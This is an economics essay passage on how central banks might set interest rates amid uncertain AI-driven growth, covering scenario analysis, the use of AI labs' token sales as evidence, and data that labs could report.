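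The rule's weakness is that AI could change the normal level of unemployment. If AI displaced workers who could not easily find other jobs, the rule would cut rates anyway. The rule would also respond slowly if growth accelerated. If the neutral rate jumped three points and inflation rose to 3%, the rule would raise rates by half a point a quarter and take a year and a half to catch up.

Fed staff have begun to use scenario analysis. Officials work out the right interest rate for each scenario and then weigh the scenarios, rather than relying on a single forecast. The rates and probabilities below are invented.

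| | Probability | Right interest rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boom | 55% | 4.5% | 2.48 |
| Lasting gain, with inflation falling | 25% | 4.0% | 1.00 |
| Acceleration | 5% | 7.0% | 0.35 |
| Bad ending | 15% | 1.5% | 0.23 |
| Average | | | 4.05% |

If the official doubles the probability of an acceleration to 10% and lowers the probability of the ordinary boom by the same amount, the average rises by only 0.13 points. Doubling the probability of a bad ending in the same way lowers the average by 0.45 points. On these numbers, judging the risk of a crash correctly matters more than judging the chance of very fast growth.

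But a central bank should not simply set the average. It can cut rates within days of a crash, so it does not need to cut much in advance, whereas inflation that people have come to expect takes years to remove. Scenario analysis is therefore more useful for planning how to respond if a scenario occurs than for setting today's rate. Scenario analysis also makes it easy for officials to choose probabilities that support what they already wanted to do.

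Waiting for confirmed data, as Musalem recommends, protects against the mistake of the 1970s but could take years. It makes more sense for rate cuts than for rate rises. If growth accelerated, the first confirmed sign might be inflation caused by people spending their expected gains, and the Fed would then be late in raising rates.

Greenspan acted early on company data, and it worked. But he looked for errors in the official statistics by comparing them with profits across many industries. The AI data available now come mainly from a few sellers and from executives who chose to adopt the technology, so the evidence is much narrower. Many of the people who supply it also have shares to sell.

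### Should central banks use token sales?

AI labs know their token sales within days, while the first estimate of GDP takes a month and revisions continue for years. Token sales also show what customers pay, which is better evidence than surveys of what executives hope for. If AI is going to have a large effect, token sales should rise before productivity does, because firms have to buy tokens before they can produce anything with them.

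The argument against using token sales as evidence of faster growth is that a sale does not show what the customer produced, and that investors' money supports some of the demand. The ECB warns that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". A central bank that added token sales to its estimate of potential output would be treating customers' spending on AI as if it were the output AI lets them produce.

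Officials should therefore use token sales to judge which case they are in, but not to estimate the output gap. They would learn more from a fall in sales than from a rise. If sales fell for two quarters in a row in 80% of bad endings but only 5% of the time otherwise, such a fall would multiply the odds of a bad ending by 16 and raise its probability from 15% to 74%. Continued growth is normal in the other three cases, so it would be much less useful for telling them apart.

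Better data from AI companies would make their sales figures more useful as evidence. Korinek and McKelvey want to know how labs split computing between training and customers, what margins they earn, and what their output is worth to users. Central banks could also ask for other data.

| What companies could report | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Sales by customers' industry and country | How much is final spending, and where to look for productivity gains |
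| Share of computing used for training | How much is investment |
| Cost of serving customers | Whether prices are falling because of efficiency or shrinking margins |
| Monthly price of a fixed set of tasks | Whether the fall in prices is slowing |
| Sales to companies they or their investors partly own | How much demand depends on circular financing |

Matching the first item with payroll and tax records would be the most valuable step, because statisticians could then see whether firms that buy more AI produce more, hire less or do neither.

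Collecting the data would be fairly easy because a handful of companies make most of the sales, but publishing it would be hard because, with so few companies, a competitor could work out one company's figures from the total. Central banks could keep the figures confidential, as they already do with returns from commercial banks. But they lack the legal power over AI labs that they have over commercial banks, so they would probably have to start with volunteers, and companies with bad news would be the least likely to volunteer. Changing the national accounts would take much longer. Korinek and McKelvey note that statisticians took decades to start counting research as investment.
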